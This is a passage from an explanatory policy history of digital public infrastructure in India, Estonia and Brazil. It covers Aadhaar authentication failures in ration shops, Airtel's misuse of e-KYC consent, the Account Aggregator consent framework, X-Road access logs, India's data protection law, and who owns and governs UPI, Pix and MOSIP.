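### When the fingerprint fails

UIDAI's fingerprint success rate of about 75% gives a rough idea of how much a ration shop depends on its fallback procedure for when the normal check fails. If each attempt succeeded three times in four and failures were independent, three attempts in a row would fail in 1.6% of visits (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). Over twelve monthly visits, about one household in six would fail all three attempts at least once. In reality failures aren't independent, because a worn finger is still worn at the next attempt, so the problem affects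 fewer households but recurs every month.

The phone code is the usual fallback in Mudliar's account. It helps a family that has a phone, keeps the same number, pays for the connection and can reach whoever is carrying the phone. When the main earner takes the only phone to work, the family can't collect its grain until he can read them the code. Many households send a child to the shop instead, because children's fingerprints scan better. In official data that Mudliar obtained for rural Rajasthan, children from families below the poverty line did a disproportionate share of the scanning, which can make them miss days of school.

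A human override avoids these problems if officials use it. The smartcard trial had one from the start. Muralidharan and his colleagues write that comparable provisions in Jharkhand were "de facto not available". They found no sign that shops with worse data connections had worse results, so better internet alone would probably not have fixed the problem there.

Andhra Pradesh's later Aadhaar-based ration system also had an override that let a village officer clear a card by hand. The News Minute published an analysis of the state's data in which the number of cards cleared this way stayed the same for 16 months while the number of failed scans varied. The analysis concluded that the override did not work as advertised. A more charitable explanation is that officials kept a fixed list of people whose fingers never scan, which would help those people but nobody whose scan failed unexpectedly.

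India's central government added a fallback for rations in October 2017, a month after Santoshi Kumari's death. It told states not to cancel cards for lack of Aadhaar, and told dealers to hand over grain when the scan failed and record it in a register. No before-and-after study has examined whether this restored access. Mudliar's 2026 description of households going without when they have no matching finger and no phone code suggests that the order did not reach every shop. Dealers also have a reason to ignore it. If the government deducts grain that lacks a fingerprint record, a dealer who trusts the customer may have to pay for it.

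Face authentication is the latest alternative for people whose fingerprints have worn down. UIDAI announced in August 2025 that it had carried out two billion face checks, twice as many as in January. Manual work doesn't wear down faces as it does fingerprints, so this could help some of the people whom fingerprint checks exclude, especially as an additional option. But it needs a working camera and a connection, and officials can make it compulsory too. In July 2025 the ministry for women and children required face recognition before childcare centres could hand out take-home food to pregnant women, new mothers and parents of small children. Workers at the centres, who often knew these families by sight, complained of poor phones and weak signals.

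### Was the compulsion reversed?

People tried to reverse these requirements in several places, with partial success. The Supreme Court's limits on compulsory linking did not extend to welfare. Jharkhand dropped reconciliation in 2017 and brought it back in August 2018. India's central government postponed the rule on rural wages several times and then enforced it. The lower FASTag surcharge is a small reversal, and Estonia had little to reverse because its law left the alternatives in place.

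The central government, the states and ration dealers each hold part of the power to reverse compulsion in rations. The central government can stop demanding Aadhaar, and a state can suspend its own deductions, as Jharkhand did on its own. The dealer decides whether a woman whose finger won't scan gets her rice. An override therefore needs a rule that protects dealers from losing grain when they use it, and an official who checks that they use it.

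Nobody has published the cost of restoring a general alternative to the fingerprint. That cost would include some fraud, because people can abuse a manual procedure. Andhra Pradesh's trial suggests that the cost is tolerable, since leakage fell even with generous overrides. In Jharkhand, the researchers estimated that fake cards made up no more than 3% of the total before the fingerprint machines were introduced, which limits how much the state could have lost by trusting people.

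The missed meals and the wages lost on repeated trips to the shop cannot be recovered. The state could have restored the cancelled cards, but it had not told the cardholders that it was cancelling them. Three years later, according to Drèze and his colleagues, it still had not released the list of cancelled cards.

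## Consent to the sharing of data

In Jharkhand, a family could lose its rations because a fingerprint scan failed. A successful scan can also harm people if the firm collecting it uses it for something they never agreed to. Customers of Bharti Airtel, one of India's largest phone companies, complained of this in 2017.

### The Airtel accounts

Kaushik (2017) recounts in *Airtel Payments Bank Fined for Aadhaar Misuse* that the telecoms department required phone companies to check every number against Aadhaar. Customers scanned a fingerprint in a shop, and UIDAI sent their details to Airtel through its e-KYC service. Airtel allegedly used the same checks to open accounts for these customers at its sister company, Airtel Payments Bank, without their informed consent. Their cooking gas subsidies then went to the new accounts, because NPCI's directory routes a subsidy to whichever bank most recently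 linked an account to the person's Aadhaar number.

The Wire reported that more than 2.3 million customers had received about ₹470 million in subsidies in accounts they did not know they had. Kaushik, writing a week later, put the subsidies at ₹1.9 billion. UIDAI suspended the e-KYC licences of Airtel and Airtel Payments Bank in December 2017, and BloombergQuint's *UIDAI Suspends Airtel, Airtel Payments Bank’s eKYC Licence* (2017) described this as the authority's strongest action yet. UIDAI also fined the bank ₹25 million. The Reserve Bank of India (2018), which had inspected the bank in November 2017 after complaints and press reports, fined it another ₹50 million. Using The Wire's customer count, the two fines came to about ₹33 per customer. The Reserve Bank said it was not ruling on whether the bank's agreements with its customers were valid.

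Airtel's customers had authenticated themselves but had authorised only the check on their phone number. Banerjee argues that e-KYC does not clearly separate authentication from authorisation. A customer can use the same fingerprint to confirm a phone number or to open a bank account, and the fingerprint does not record which one the customer intended.

Informed consent requires that a person understand what she is agreeing to and be able to refuse without losing something unrelated. Fraudsters have persuaded UPI users to type their PIN to "receive" money, although typing a PIN only sends it. The banks had these victims' authorisation but not their informed consent, because the victims did not understand that they were sending money.

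### One loan request, step by step

The Account Aggregator framework, one Indian system that had rules before it had users, requires customers to consent separately to each purpose for which their data is shared.

The lender first sends the aggregator a consent request. Under the current directions of the Reserve Bank of India (2025), the resulting consent record must identify the customer, the information, the purpose and the recipient. It also carries a creation date, an expiry date, the aggregator's signature and an address that receives a notice each time someone uses the consent. A technical standard from the Reserve Bank's IT subsidiary adds fields, including how often the lender may fetch the data and how long it may use them.

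The aggregator then authenticates Meena, usually with a code sent to her phone, and asks banks whether they hold accounts under her number. In July, Sahamati (2026), the industry's self-regulatory body, added a rule to its code of conduct that banks must also check a customer's tax number if they have it. Meena picks an account, reads the terms and either refuses or approves, and her approval authorises the sharing.

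If she approves, the aggregator presents the signed record to her bank. The bank checks that the consent is valid, that the dates and use match, and that the aggregator is genuine. It then digitally signs the statements, so the lender can detect any alteration, and sends them immediately.

Encryption keeps the aggregator from reading the customer's data. The lender creates a temporary pair of keys, one private and one public, and sends the public key with its request. The bank creates its own pair. Each side combines its own private key with the other's public key to produce the same secret, which the bank uses to encrypt the file. The aggregator handles only the two public keys, from which nobody can feasibly work out the secret. The Reserve Bank also forbids aggregators from keeping any of the customer's financial information.

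The terms of Meena's consent might look like this:

| Term | Meena's loan request | What holds the lender to it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | One savings account | The bank sends nothing else |
| Period covered | The past 12 months | The bank sends only those months |
| Frequency | Once | The aggregator or bank can refuse a second request |
| Expiry of consent | In 30 days | The bank refuses later requests |
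| Purpose | Deciding on this loan | The lender's promise, under its regulator's rules |
| Data life | 24 hours | The lender's promise, under its regulator's rules |

The bank can enforce the first four terms because it still holds the data when it checks them. The last two matter only once the lender has its own copy. The Reserve Bank forbids the lender to use or disclose the data except as the consent record specifies, but neither the bank nor the aggregator can see what happens inside the lender's systems.

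Data life, which is how long the lender may use the data it receives, is a particularly weak protection. Sahamati gives 24 hours as an example for a loan decision. A sample request in javajack's *5.15 AA technical protocol detail*, an unofficial guide for developers, sets it at a year, and the format accepts either. When the period ends, Sahamati expects the lender to "delete" the data but interprets this as a "soft delete", under which the lender must stop using the statements but may archive them to meet record-keeping laws or handle later complaints.

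Meena can revoke all or part of her consent. The aggregator then sends the bank a new record, and the bank stops supplying the data she no longer consents to share. Sahamati's code bars lenders from asking for irrevocable consent, combining two purposes in one request, or getting her to sign a wider permission elsewhere in the application that lets them reuse the data to sell her something. Sahamati enforces the code through checklists and public dashboards, but the code does not include penalties.

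*Ownership and Flow Primitives for Scalable Consent Management in Digital Public Infrastructures* (Vaidyanathan, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to control data after sharing. Instead of a copy, the recipient would get a pointer to the original record, with an expiry date. Each request to read the record would go through the owner's side, so the owner could stop it. This would help when a lender needs to look at a statement only once or twice. But it would not stop the lender from saving what it had read, and lenders have legal reasons to keep evidence for their decisions.

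### How people are asked

Monthly consents rose from 7.7 million in April 2024 to 20.8 million in December 2025, according to Sahamati's *Credit Reimagined* (2026). IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem facilitates nearly 3.8 crore financial services in FY26* (2026) reports that the network was handling more than 700,000 a day by June 2026. The total number of consents passed 500 million in September, when Sahamati also counted more than six billion data fetches, or about 12 for each consent.

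Many consents therefore allow data to be fetched repeatedly. Some come from the nearly 60 million people who use apps that show all their accounts in one place, and who presumably want regular updates. Others come from borrowers. Of the 16 lenders in Sahamati's survey, 12 used the framework to monitor borrowers after paying out a loan and seven used it to collect debts. Monthly fetches once fell by 22.5% while the number of consents kept growing, and Sahamati attributes the fall to its fair-use standards.

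Those standards limit what a lender may do after making a loan. It may fetch data for monitoring only while the loan is active, and for collection only when a payment is more than a day late. For a two-month loan, the consent can last no more than five months. If Meena repays early, the lender must offer her a way to revoke her consent, and must stop fetching her data even if she doesn't. These rules are sensible, but the lender's own software applies them, and the bank can't tell whether Meena has repaid a loan from another company.

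Lenders also have considerable influence over how customers see the request. Sahamati lets them design the consent screens with the aggregator, which must own the result and display its name. The aggregator may also give the lender aggregate figures on where customers give up, so that the two can improve the process. This can fix a confusing screen, but it can also make refusal less likely, and a lender earns nothing from a customer who refuses. Sahamati tries to limit this in its *Consent Guidelines*, which require the screen to show the purpose, the data life, the frequency and a way to leave, and to explain before the customer approves that she can cancel.

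Trikanad and colleagues describe the framework as consent-based by design but note that lenders often nudge people into it during a loan application. Sahamati reports that credit records are often enough for a small personal loan, and that non-bank lenders use bank data when a customer wants to borrow more or has failed to qualify without it. The request for bank data therefore tends to come when people most need to agree, which makes the nudge stronger. The code requires separate consents for assessing and monitoring a loan, but a lender can present both before paying out any money.

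However, borrowers can often refuse to use an aggregator. According to indicative figures that Sahamati obtained from one technology provider, 47% of bank statements in retail lending still reach lenders as PDFs or scans, 37% through aggregators and 16% through net banking. At Aye Finance, which lends to small businesses, nearly 60% of new customers share bank data through an aggregator, so about 40% get a loan some other way.

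The framework improved on earlier practice. According to the same figures, about 40% of statements previously came through net banking, where the borrower typically gave her password to software that read the whole account. A consent record that names one account and twelve months allows much narrower access. The framework has probably also helped some people to borrow, since 18.2% of the loans made with it at the institutions Sahamati studied went to people with no credit history.

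We know much less about whether customers understand what they approve. Sahamati's report gives a fulfilment rate of 65–70%, up from 35–40%, but this mostly reflects whether banks deliver the data. It does not count refusals or revocations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that people who face too many requests may stop considering the implications. This is plausible, but they did not test it on users. Researchers could do so by asking a sample of borrowers, a week after they consent, what they agreed to and for how long.

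Customers have also had little choice of aggregator. Business Standard's *Interoperability within AA network may reduce drop-offs at lender's end* (2026) reports that lenders usually connected to only four or five of the 17 aggregators, so a borrower who had registered with another had to register again or give up. The Reserve Bank has ordered aggregators to interoperate by 31 December 2026. Customers could then use one aggregator everywhere, which would make old consents easier to find and revoke.

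### Estonia's record of who looked

In Estonia, a law must permit requests for data between public bodies, but most of these requests do not need the consent of the people concerned. The Public Information Act requires the state to establish each of its databases by a legal act that sets out what the database holds and why. The state may not collect the same data in more than one database. The Data Protection Inspectorate, the national regulator, reviews the plan for a new database before it opens.

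X-Road then keeps evidence of each request. Every organisation connects through its own security server, which signs outgoing messages with the organisation's key and has them timestamped. The servers at both ends keep the signed messages. If the benefits office asks the population register for a woman's address, neither can later deny its part in the exchange. The agency that runs X-Road does not see the contents.

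Since 2017, people have been able to see part of this record by logging in to the state portal with their identity card. A page called the Data Tracker lists the bodies that have looked at their data, with dates and reasons. Anyone who doesn't recognise a body on the list can ask it for an explanation or complain to the inspectorate, which has fined officials for looking people up without a work reason.

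The Data Tracker covers only the databases that have joined it, and the state can hide queries made for criminal investigations. The log shows that an official opened a record but not what she did with it afterwards, such as whether she read it out over the phone.

Inspection also happens only after any damage is done. In July 2021 a man in Tallinn exploited a flaw in a state service and downloaded the identity photographs of about 286,000 people. Officials noticed the unusual number of queries, and the police arrested him and seized the files. Good records made it much easier for the state to notify everyone affected, but he had already copied the photographs.

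### Asking first or checking afterwards

Consent lets a person stop a transfer before it happens, the only point at which she can be certain of keeping the data private. But it relies on one decision, which she often makes in a hurry and on terms that the other side wrote. It also makes her responsible for risks that she cannot assess, such as whether a lender's archive is secure. And when the state asks for her data, she may have no real option to refuse. If she needs a pension, she will agree to share whatever the pension office asks to see.

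Inspection requires nothing of a citizen when her data is shared, and it works even when she would have had no real choice about consent. It can also catch misuse that she could not have predicted. But it deters officials only if somebody reads the logs and a regulator punishes the misuse they find. Most people will probably never open the Data Tracker, although an official who knows that anyone might look has some reason to behave. A log also cannot correct a bad law. If parliament lets the tax office read everyone's bank statements, the log will accurately record every query, but all of them will be lawful.

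A country can use both consent and a legal basis with a visible log. India's aggregator system already logs transfers, since banks must record each request and each consent names an address where notices of its use are sent. Estonia has added a service through which people can consent to a private company receiving the state's records about them. Consent seems better suited to dealings with private firms that compete for customers, and a legal basis with a visible log to dealings with the state. India's new data protection law relies on consent for private firms but does little to provide a legal basis with a visible log for the state.

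### India's data protection law

India's Supreme Court recognised a right to privacy in 2017, and Parliament passed the *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* six years later. The Act lets the government bring different provisions into force on different dates. The government published detailed rules in November 2025 and set three dates:

| Part of the law | In force |
|---|---|
| The Data Protection Board, the new regulator | November 2025 |
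| Registration of consent managers | 13 November 2026 |
| Most duties on those who handle data, people's rights over their data, penalties, exemptions for the state | 13 May 2027 |

A consent manager is a company through which a person can give, review and withdraw consent, extending the Account Aggregator model from finance to all kinds of business. Under the 2025 rules, a manager must not be able to read the data it helps to share, must keep records of consents for at least seven years, and must avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that want the data. It must also have a net worth of at least ₹20 million, the same minimum that the Reserve Bank sets for aggregators.

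Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, points out that applications go to the Board and asks whether the Board is ready. When registration opened, the Board had no chairperson or members to read them. The IT ministry had advertised for a chairperson and four members on 6 May. An official quoted in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) said the ministry had not settled the appointments by 14 November. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported on 14 November that the ministry had opened the application portal.

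In early December 2026, companies can apply to become consent managers, but the rights that consent managers are supposed to help people use do not yet exist under the Act. *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026) confirms that the wider duties and penalties start in May. Until then, companies are mainly subject to older rules from 2011, which don't cover the government.

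Once the remaining provisions take effect, the state will have much more freedom than a company to process personal data. PRS India's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023* (2023), a brief for legislators, said that the state might not need consent to process data for permits, licences, benefits and services. That is defensible, because a woman who needs rations could not freely refuse consent. Estonia takes a similar view. The 2025 rules also require public bodies to use only the data necessary for these purposes and to keep that data secure.

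The other exemptions are harder to defend. *Section 17(2) in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (Indian Kanoon, 2023) lets the government exempt named state bodies from the entire Act on grounds that include national security and public order. The law firm ELP concludes in *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026) that people whose data such a body holds would have no notice, no rights and no access to the Board, so the body could not breach the Act. A government can reasonably keep some investigations secret, but Estonia does this by hiding particular queries, and the agencies that make them remain subject to the law.

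Another exemption applies to every public body without the government having to announce it. The Act's text, as reproduced by DPDP Wiki, a compliance firm's guide, frees the state from having to erase personal data when a person withdraws consent or the data has served its purpose, and removes the person's right to demand erasure. A company that no longer needs Meena's address will have to delete it unless another law requires the company to keep it, but a ministry may keep it indefinitely. The government can also exempt any organisation from any provision if it announces the exemption within five years of the Act taking effect.

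### What withdrawal can and cannot undo

Regulators tried to undo what Airtel had done. UIDAI cut off its access to e-KYC, though it soon granted partial relief, and Airtel promised to return the subsidies to customers' earlier accounts. These steps corrected one company's conduct without changing the design that had made it possible. The Supreme Court narrowed private use of Aadhaar in 2018, and Parliament restored much of it the next year. The Reserve Bank's order on interoperability goes further because it changes how every aggregator connects, but it counts as a reversal only if customers can use any aggregator with any lender after 31 December.

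Customers have more power here than in any of the earlier cases, because they can revoke consent without going to a court or a ministry. But revoking consent stops only future transfers from a bank to a lender. Only the lender's regulator can check what the lender has archived, and only Parliament or the central government can narrow the exemptions for the state.

Revoking consent takes the customer a few minutes if she remembers which aggregator she used. Airtel's ₹75 million in fines is the only public figure for the cost of mishandling consent on a large scale, and it was much less than the ₹1.9 billion that Kaushik says went to the wrong accounts. Nobody has published what it would cost lenders to separate, track and delete data by purpose, which they would have to do to make revocation fully effective.

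Money sent to the wrong account can be returned, but a copy of someone's data can't be recalled with any certainty. The lender may have passed it to a debt collector or used it to train a model that scores other borrowers. If Meena revokes her consent the day after the lender receives her statements, her bank will send nothing more, but the lender can still keep a year of her purchase records for as long as record-keeping laws allow.

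## Who owns, runs and regulates the system

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) wrote the rules under which a lender keeps Meena's bank statements, and an industry body added the details. Only a few organisations can change those rules if they turn out badly. The same is true of every system in this history, and who those organisations are helps explain why some early choices were easier to correct than others.

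### Four jobs

A shared system needs an owner, who holds the assets and can sell, transfer or close them. An operator runs it day to day. A rule-maker decides who may connect and on what terms, and a supervisor checks that everyone, including the operator, follows the rules. In a covered market, for example, these might be a landlord who owns the hall, a manager who lets the stalls, a council that sets the opening hours and an inspector who tests the scales.

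| System | Owner | Operator | Rule-maker | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar | The Indian state | UIDAI | Parliament, the IT ministry and UIDAI | No separate regulator |
| UPI | NPCI, which banks and payment firms own | NPCI | NPCI, under the RBI | The RBI |
| Pix | Brazil's central bank | The central bank | The central bank | The central bank |
| X-Road in Estonia | A joint Nordic institute (software) and the state (network) | Information System Authority | Estonian government | Data Protection Inspectorate |

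UIDAI runs Aadhaar, writes most of its detailed regulations and polices the companies that use it. It could therefore introduce Virtual IDs and start replacing its matching software without a new law. Outsiders have much less influence. The national auditor could criticise UIDAI for not collecting penalties from its contractor but couldn't collect them itself, and no independent regulator can order a public test of the system's accuracy.

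Estonia has divided these responsibilities most widely. Its Information System Authority runs the national X-Road network, but the software belongs to the Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions, a non-profit association that Estonia and Finland founded in Tallinn in 2017. Iceland joined later. Finland had adopted X-Road for its public services, and if the two governments had kept developing it separately, they would probably have ended up with incompatible versions. They now share the cost and agree on changes to the common version.

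Agreement takes time, and Estonia can't add a feature to the common software if its partners object. A new version also doesn't take effect everywhere at once, because each organisation has to upgrade its own security server. But Estonia can leave the partnership and could develop its own version again to keep the network running, because it published the code in 2016 under a licence that lets anyone copy and alter it.

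### The company that runs UPI

The RBI and the Indian Banks' Association, a trade body, set up NPCI in 2008 as a not-for-profit company. According to ORF, an Indian think tank, many Indian banks could not afford the global payment networks' fees. Ten banks each took a tenth of the shares. Prashant Reddy T. and Yogesh Byadwal count 65 shareholders today and report that state-owned banks have always held the majority (*To Whom is NPCI Accountable?*, The India Forum, 2026). NPCI also took over the switch, built by a publicly funded institute, that connects the country's cash machines, so it had income from the start.

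Bank ownership of NPCI helped with the problem that trapped the 1,000 traders. A bank gains little by joining a payment system that hardly anyone uses, but NPCI's owners included several of the country's largest banks, which could agree to connect together. UPI opened with 21 banks in 2016. Parsheera's essay for CASI adds that an industry-owned company can decide faster than a government department, and hire and buy more freely. *The organisation of digital payments in India* credits UPI's growth partly to an architecture that lets many outside companies build apps, and partly to the lack of fees for users.

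NPCI can also correct its own mistakes quickly. UPI originally let anyone send another person a request for money. Fraudsters used these requests to get victims to enter their PINs, and Reddy and Byadwal list this "pull function" among NPCI's poor design choices. In July 2025 NPCI told banks to stop processing such requests between individuals from that October. The change took about two months and required no court case or new law.

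Citizens have few ways to compel NPCI to act. In 2019 the Central Information Commission, which settles freedom-of-information disputes, ruled that NPCI is not a public authority, so people can't use the Right to Information Act to get its documents. The commission reasoned that the government owns no NPCI shares directly, appoints none of its directors and doesn't control its daily work. Reddy and Byadwal find this unconvincing because state-owned banks hold more than half the shares and the national auditor appoints NPCI's auditor, as it does for government companies. They add that the finance minister at the time told Parliament that NPCI would be a public sector corporation, and that ₹87.3 billion of public money was allocated between 2021 and 2025 to support card and UPI payments.

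Trikanad and colleagues call NPCI a private consortium. The state controls most of its shares through state-owned banks, but the company answers to the public as a private firm would. A shopkeeper who wants to know why NPCI changed a rule has no more right to see its minutes than to see a private bank's.

The RBI supervises NPCI under a 2007 payments law. Since May 2025 it has done so through a six-member board. The central government nominates three of the members and also controls most of NPCI's owners. This arrangement makes it easy for ministers to get their way over UPI, but it is a poor safeguard against their own mistakes.

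### The plan for a rival

The RBI worried about NPCI's position before most of NPCI's critics did. The RBI's *Policy Paper on Authorisation of New Retail Payment Systems* (2019) aimed to reduce concentration risk, the danger that too much depends on one operator. The RBI's *Authorisation of Payment Systems* listed NPCI as the only operator of at least seven systems, from cash machines to UPI. BloombergQuint's *RBI plans to set up alternative retail payments system* reported that the central bank also feared this position created conditions for monopolistic behaviour over service, access and charges.

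In August 2020 the RBI invited companies to set up a "new umbrella entity", a second national operator of retail payment systems. Under the RBI's *Framework for authorisation of pan-India Umbrella Entity for Retail Payments*, the company needed at least ₹5 billion in capital and, unlike NPCI, could run for profit. No single promoter could hold more than 40%, and promoters had to be owned and controlled by resident Indians. Trilegal's *Framework for Authorisation of Pan-India Umbrella Entity for Retail Payments* notes that the final version of the framework added interoperability with NPCI to the new company's tasks.

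Six consortia applied in 2021 for a licence to run a rival to NPCI. Amazon, Google and Facebook took part with Indian partners that included Reliance, the Tata group and several private banks. The RBI had hoped to finish the process within six months, but in August 2021 it put the plan on hold over concerns about data safety, according to Mint's *'Didn't get any good plan for NPCI rival'* (2023). In April 2023 T. Rabi Sankar, a deputy governor, told a reporter that the RBI had not wanted "a substitute of existing ideas or technologies" and had seen nothing innovative in the proposals. He ended with "That is where it lies at this point", and the RBI transcript contains no formal cancellation. The RBI has not issued a licence.

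The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) had included novelty in its plan from the start, but by 2023 its test had changed, and novelty had displaced the concern about concentration that had prompted the plan. A new operator doesn't have to be innovative to stop a country from depending on a single operator.

Arindam Goswami of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, thinks a second operator would have failed anyway. *One switch, many businesses* (Goswami, 2026) counts 703 banks and other participants in UPI. A competent team could write a second switch in a year, but every bank would then have to connect to it, test it, staff a dispute desk and keep it running at night. On its first day, the new switch would reach only accounts that UPI already reaches. Because the two would have to interoperate, the new operator couldn't stop anyone from switching back, and splitting the traffic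 would raise both operators' cost per transaction.

This is a good argument against a rival that has to make a profit, but nobody found out whether such a rival could have survived. Goswami writes that the companies looked at a second system and "every one of them walked", when in fact they applied and the RBI gave them no licence. The argument is also weaker against a reserve switch kept as insurance. In 2023 the RBI itself proposed an emergency payment system that a handful of staff could run during a war or natural disaster.

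NPCI has kept growing. Business Standard's *NPCI launches tech arm for AI, blockchain; names Vishal Kanvaty as CEO* (2026) reported in November that NPCI had created another subsidiary, led by NPCI's chief technology officer.

### The central bank that runs Pix

Brazil's central bank owns and operates Pix's settlement system and the directory that links a phone or tax number to an account. It also writes the rules, after consulting a forum of banks, payment firms and users, and supervises the institutions that have to follow them.

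Brazil's central bank also required every institution with more than 500,000 active customer accounts to offer Pix. Smaller institutions could choose whether to join, and more than 700 institutions were ready when Pix launched in November 2020. Pix passed a billion payments a month in about a year. UPI took a little over three years to reach the same number in India, which has more than six times as many people. By February 2022, 114 million Brazilians, about two-thirds of all adults, had used Pix.

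Compulsion does not fully explain Brazil's faster adoption. A larger share of Brazilians had smartphones and bank accounts in 2020 than Indians did in 2016, and the pandemic gave people a reason to avoid cash. But the requirement removed the obstacle that a voluntary system faces, because the largest institutions all had to join at the same time.

Brazil's central bank both runs Pix and sets its rules, so it can respond quickly when something goes wrong. In 2021 gangs in Brazilian cities were kidnapping people and forcing them to empty their accounts through Pix. That October the central bank capped night-time transfers between individuals at R$1,000, and the banks had to apply the cap.

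The double role looks worse to a competitor. In June 2020 WhatsApp launched payments in Brazil using Visa's and Mastercard's networks. Within about a week the central bank ordered the two card companies to suspend the service, saying it wanted to preserve competition. The bank launched its own system, Pix, five months later. WhatsApp got permission for transfers between individuals in March 2021 and for payments to shops two years later. Checking a new service from a company with more than 100 million Brazilian users was reasonable. But a regulator about to launch its own product can't easily show that it had no other motive, and no separate body made the decision.

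Brazil's central bank has little money at stake in Pix. Goswami reports that it charges participants one centavo for every ten messages, which only covers its costs. A public body can still favour a project for the sake of its reputation, and Pix is the most popular thing the bank has ever done.

### The American trade case

In July 2025 the United States opened an investigation of Brazil under section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to foreign practices that the US judges unfair. Its subjects included electronic payments, ethanol, deforestation, corruption and intellectual property. The law gave the US Trade Representative a year to decide, until 15 July 2026 (Mann, 2026, *Brazil Tariff Decision Lands Today, With Twenty-Five Percent on the Table*). The United States imposed a 25% surcharge that month, exempting aircraft.

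The trade office's report included Pix among its reasons, according to InfoMoney's *Pix, desmatamento, etanol e corrupção* (2026). It objects that Visa, Mastercard and other American firms have to follow rules from an institution that runs a competing service and obliges large banks to offer it. The office had already noted this combination of roles in its 2022 survey of foreign trade barriers, so the complaint predates the tariff case.

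Before the decision, Brazil's foreign ministry argued in writing that Pix doesn't discriminate against foreign companies and has enlarged the payments market, and that a 25% tariff would be an "inappropriate remedy" (Emilio, 2026, *Brasil reage aos EUA*). The card industry's figures give some support to the claim about the market. Card spending in Brazil grew by about 11% in 2024, to R$4.1 trillion, but most of the growth was in credit cards. Spending on debit cards, which are closest to Pix, hardly rose.

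The US Federal Reserve also regulates banks and runs an instant payment system, FedNow. ICLE puts FedNow in the same category as Pix, but the comparison is limited because American banks can choose whether to join FedNow and a private system competes with it.

The American complaint about governance seems fair to me, in that any competitor would prefer a regulator that doesn't also run a rival service. There is much less evidence that this arrangement has harmed American firms, and a tariff on unrelated Brazilian exports does nothing to separate the two roles. A remedy that fit the complaint would move decisions about competitors to another body, such as Brazil's competition authority, and leave Pix running as it is.

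On 25 November 2026 the trade office proposed to go further, with a 10% tariff on aircraft and higher duties on sugar, and shares in Embraer, Brazil's main aircraft maker, fell about 6% (Vargas, *US Proposes 10% Tariff on Brazilian Jets*, 2026). The proposal would end the exemption for aircraft (Panamerican Dispatch, *Trump Weaponizes Tariffs Against PIX, Brazil’s Instant Payment System*, 2026). The sugar duty would be US$0.44 to US$0.60 per kilogram on imports above the quota (The Rio Times, *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar*, 2026). Raw sugar was trading at about US$0.40 per kilogram that week, so the duty would exceed the price of the sugar.

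*Brasil critica possível novo tarifaço dos Estados Unidos* (Brandão, 2026) reports that the Brazilian government called the proposed US duties unacceptable and accused Washington of pressing to interfere in Pix. The government's statement added that Brazil "will not give in to this kind of threat". In early December the duties are still only proposals. The US trade office is taking comments until 30 December, and InfoMoney's *Governo Lula chama proposta de Trump de nova taxação de 'inaceitável'* (2026) reports that Brazilian representatives may speak at a hearing.

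### Three things that "open" can mean

Governments often describe these systems as open. Trikanad and colleagues compared the principles that officials and academics attach to DPI, including openness, with how six Indian systems work: Aadhaar's e-KYC service, UPI, FASTag, DigiLocker, the Account Aggregator framework and Bharat Connect, a bill-payment service. They examined each system's ownership, governance, voluntariness, economic incentives, use of data, openness and security. They relied mainly on laws, rules, press notices and official documentation, with some research, news reports and company material.

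A study of six systems found that private companies do much of the operating and, in some cases, the regulating, with little public scrutiny. None of the six has a standing forum where the public can take part in decisions. Three held consultations, but both of DigiLocker's came after launch, and the Account Aggregator framework has held none since 2016. Bharat Connect consulted the public before its launch, and a for-profit subsidiary of NPCI now runs it. The security rules generally cover the core of a system but not the outside companies that connect to it, where most actual breaches occur, according to the study.

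A study of documents can find missing procedures more easily than it can show whether their absence harmed anyone. The ratings also involve judgment. dpi-wtf's *UPI*, an earlier version from the same project, rated the system as passing on accountability because the RBI oversees it and NPCI publishes statistics. The findings on openness are harder to dispute, since anyone can check whether a document is public.

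Suppose a programmer wants to build an app that connects to a payment system's central switch. If the code is open, she can read the software that runs the switch, look for faults and run her own copy. If the specifications are open, she can read the format of each message and write an app that would work with the switch, even if the code is secret. If access is open, she can connect her app once she meets published conditions that apply to everyone. A system can offer any one of these without the other two.

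| System | Can anyone read the code? | Are the specifications public? | Who may connect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPI | No | Not any more | Banks and approved payment firms |
| Aadhaar e-KYC | No | Yes | Organisations that UIDAI appoints |
| Account Aggregator | There is no central code | Yes | Licensed firms |
| Pix | No | Yes | Institutions that the central bank admits |
| X-Road in Estonia | Yes | Yes | Organisations that register with the state |

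Restricting access to a payment system is sensible, because a careless participant can lose other people's money. According to Trikanad and colleagues, NPCI also withdrew UPI's specifications after publishing them, which is harder to defend. Programmers now need a relationship with a bank or an approved firm before they can find out whether their ideas would work, and security researchers outside the system have lost a way to check it. Secrecy doesn't seem necessary for safety, since Brazil publishes the technical manuals for Pix. Goswami proposes that NPCI release the specification under an open licence and hand it to a body that doesn't run the switch. This would separate the rule-maker from the operator without the expense of a second NPCI.

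### Why countries chose MOSIP

Openness matters most to governments that buy their systems from abroad. In many poorer countries, one foreign supplier built the national identity system, kept the code and stored the fingerprints in its own format. When the contract ended, the government had to accept the supplier's renewal price or pay to enrol everybody again. The World Bank and other agencies that finance these projects came to treat supplier lock-in as a risk in its own right, and under their shared principles for identity systems, governments should prevent it.

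The International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore began developing MOSIP, the Modular Open Source Identity Platform, in 2018, with grants from the Gates Foundation and other donors. Any government can download the code without paying for a licence. The software has separate modules for tasks such as enrolment and authentication, with published interfaces between them, so a government can in principle change the supplier of one module and keep the rest. Morocco and the Philippines were among the first to adopt it.

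India offers other governments MOSIP, an open source identity platform whose designers learned from Aadhaar but wrote separate software. Rajkotwala and Jadhav describe it as the platform underlying Aadhaar, but Trikanad and colleagues found that Aadhaar's central database and authentication software are closed. Citizens of Morocco, which uses MOSIP, can therefore inspect their identity platform's code, but Indians can't inspect Aadhaar's.

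Countries that use MOSIP still depend on outside suppliers, mostly for the parts it leaves out. It has no engine for comparing fingerprints and irises, so each country must get one elsewhere. Morocco and the Philippines both went to IDEMIA, a French company that also sells complete closed systems. Governments also need scanners and data centres, and they usually need a contractor to fit the modules together because few ministries employ engineers who can do it. Open code did not help the Philippines with card printing either. In 2024, after long delays, the country had to end its contract with the company that printed its identity cards.

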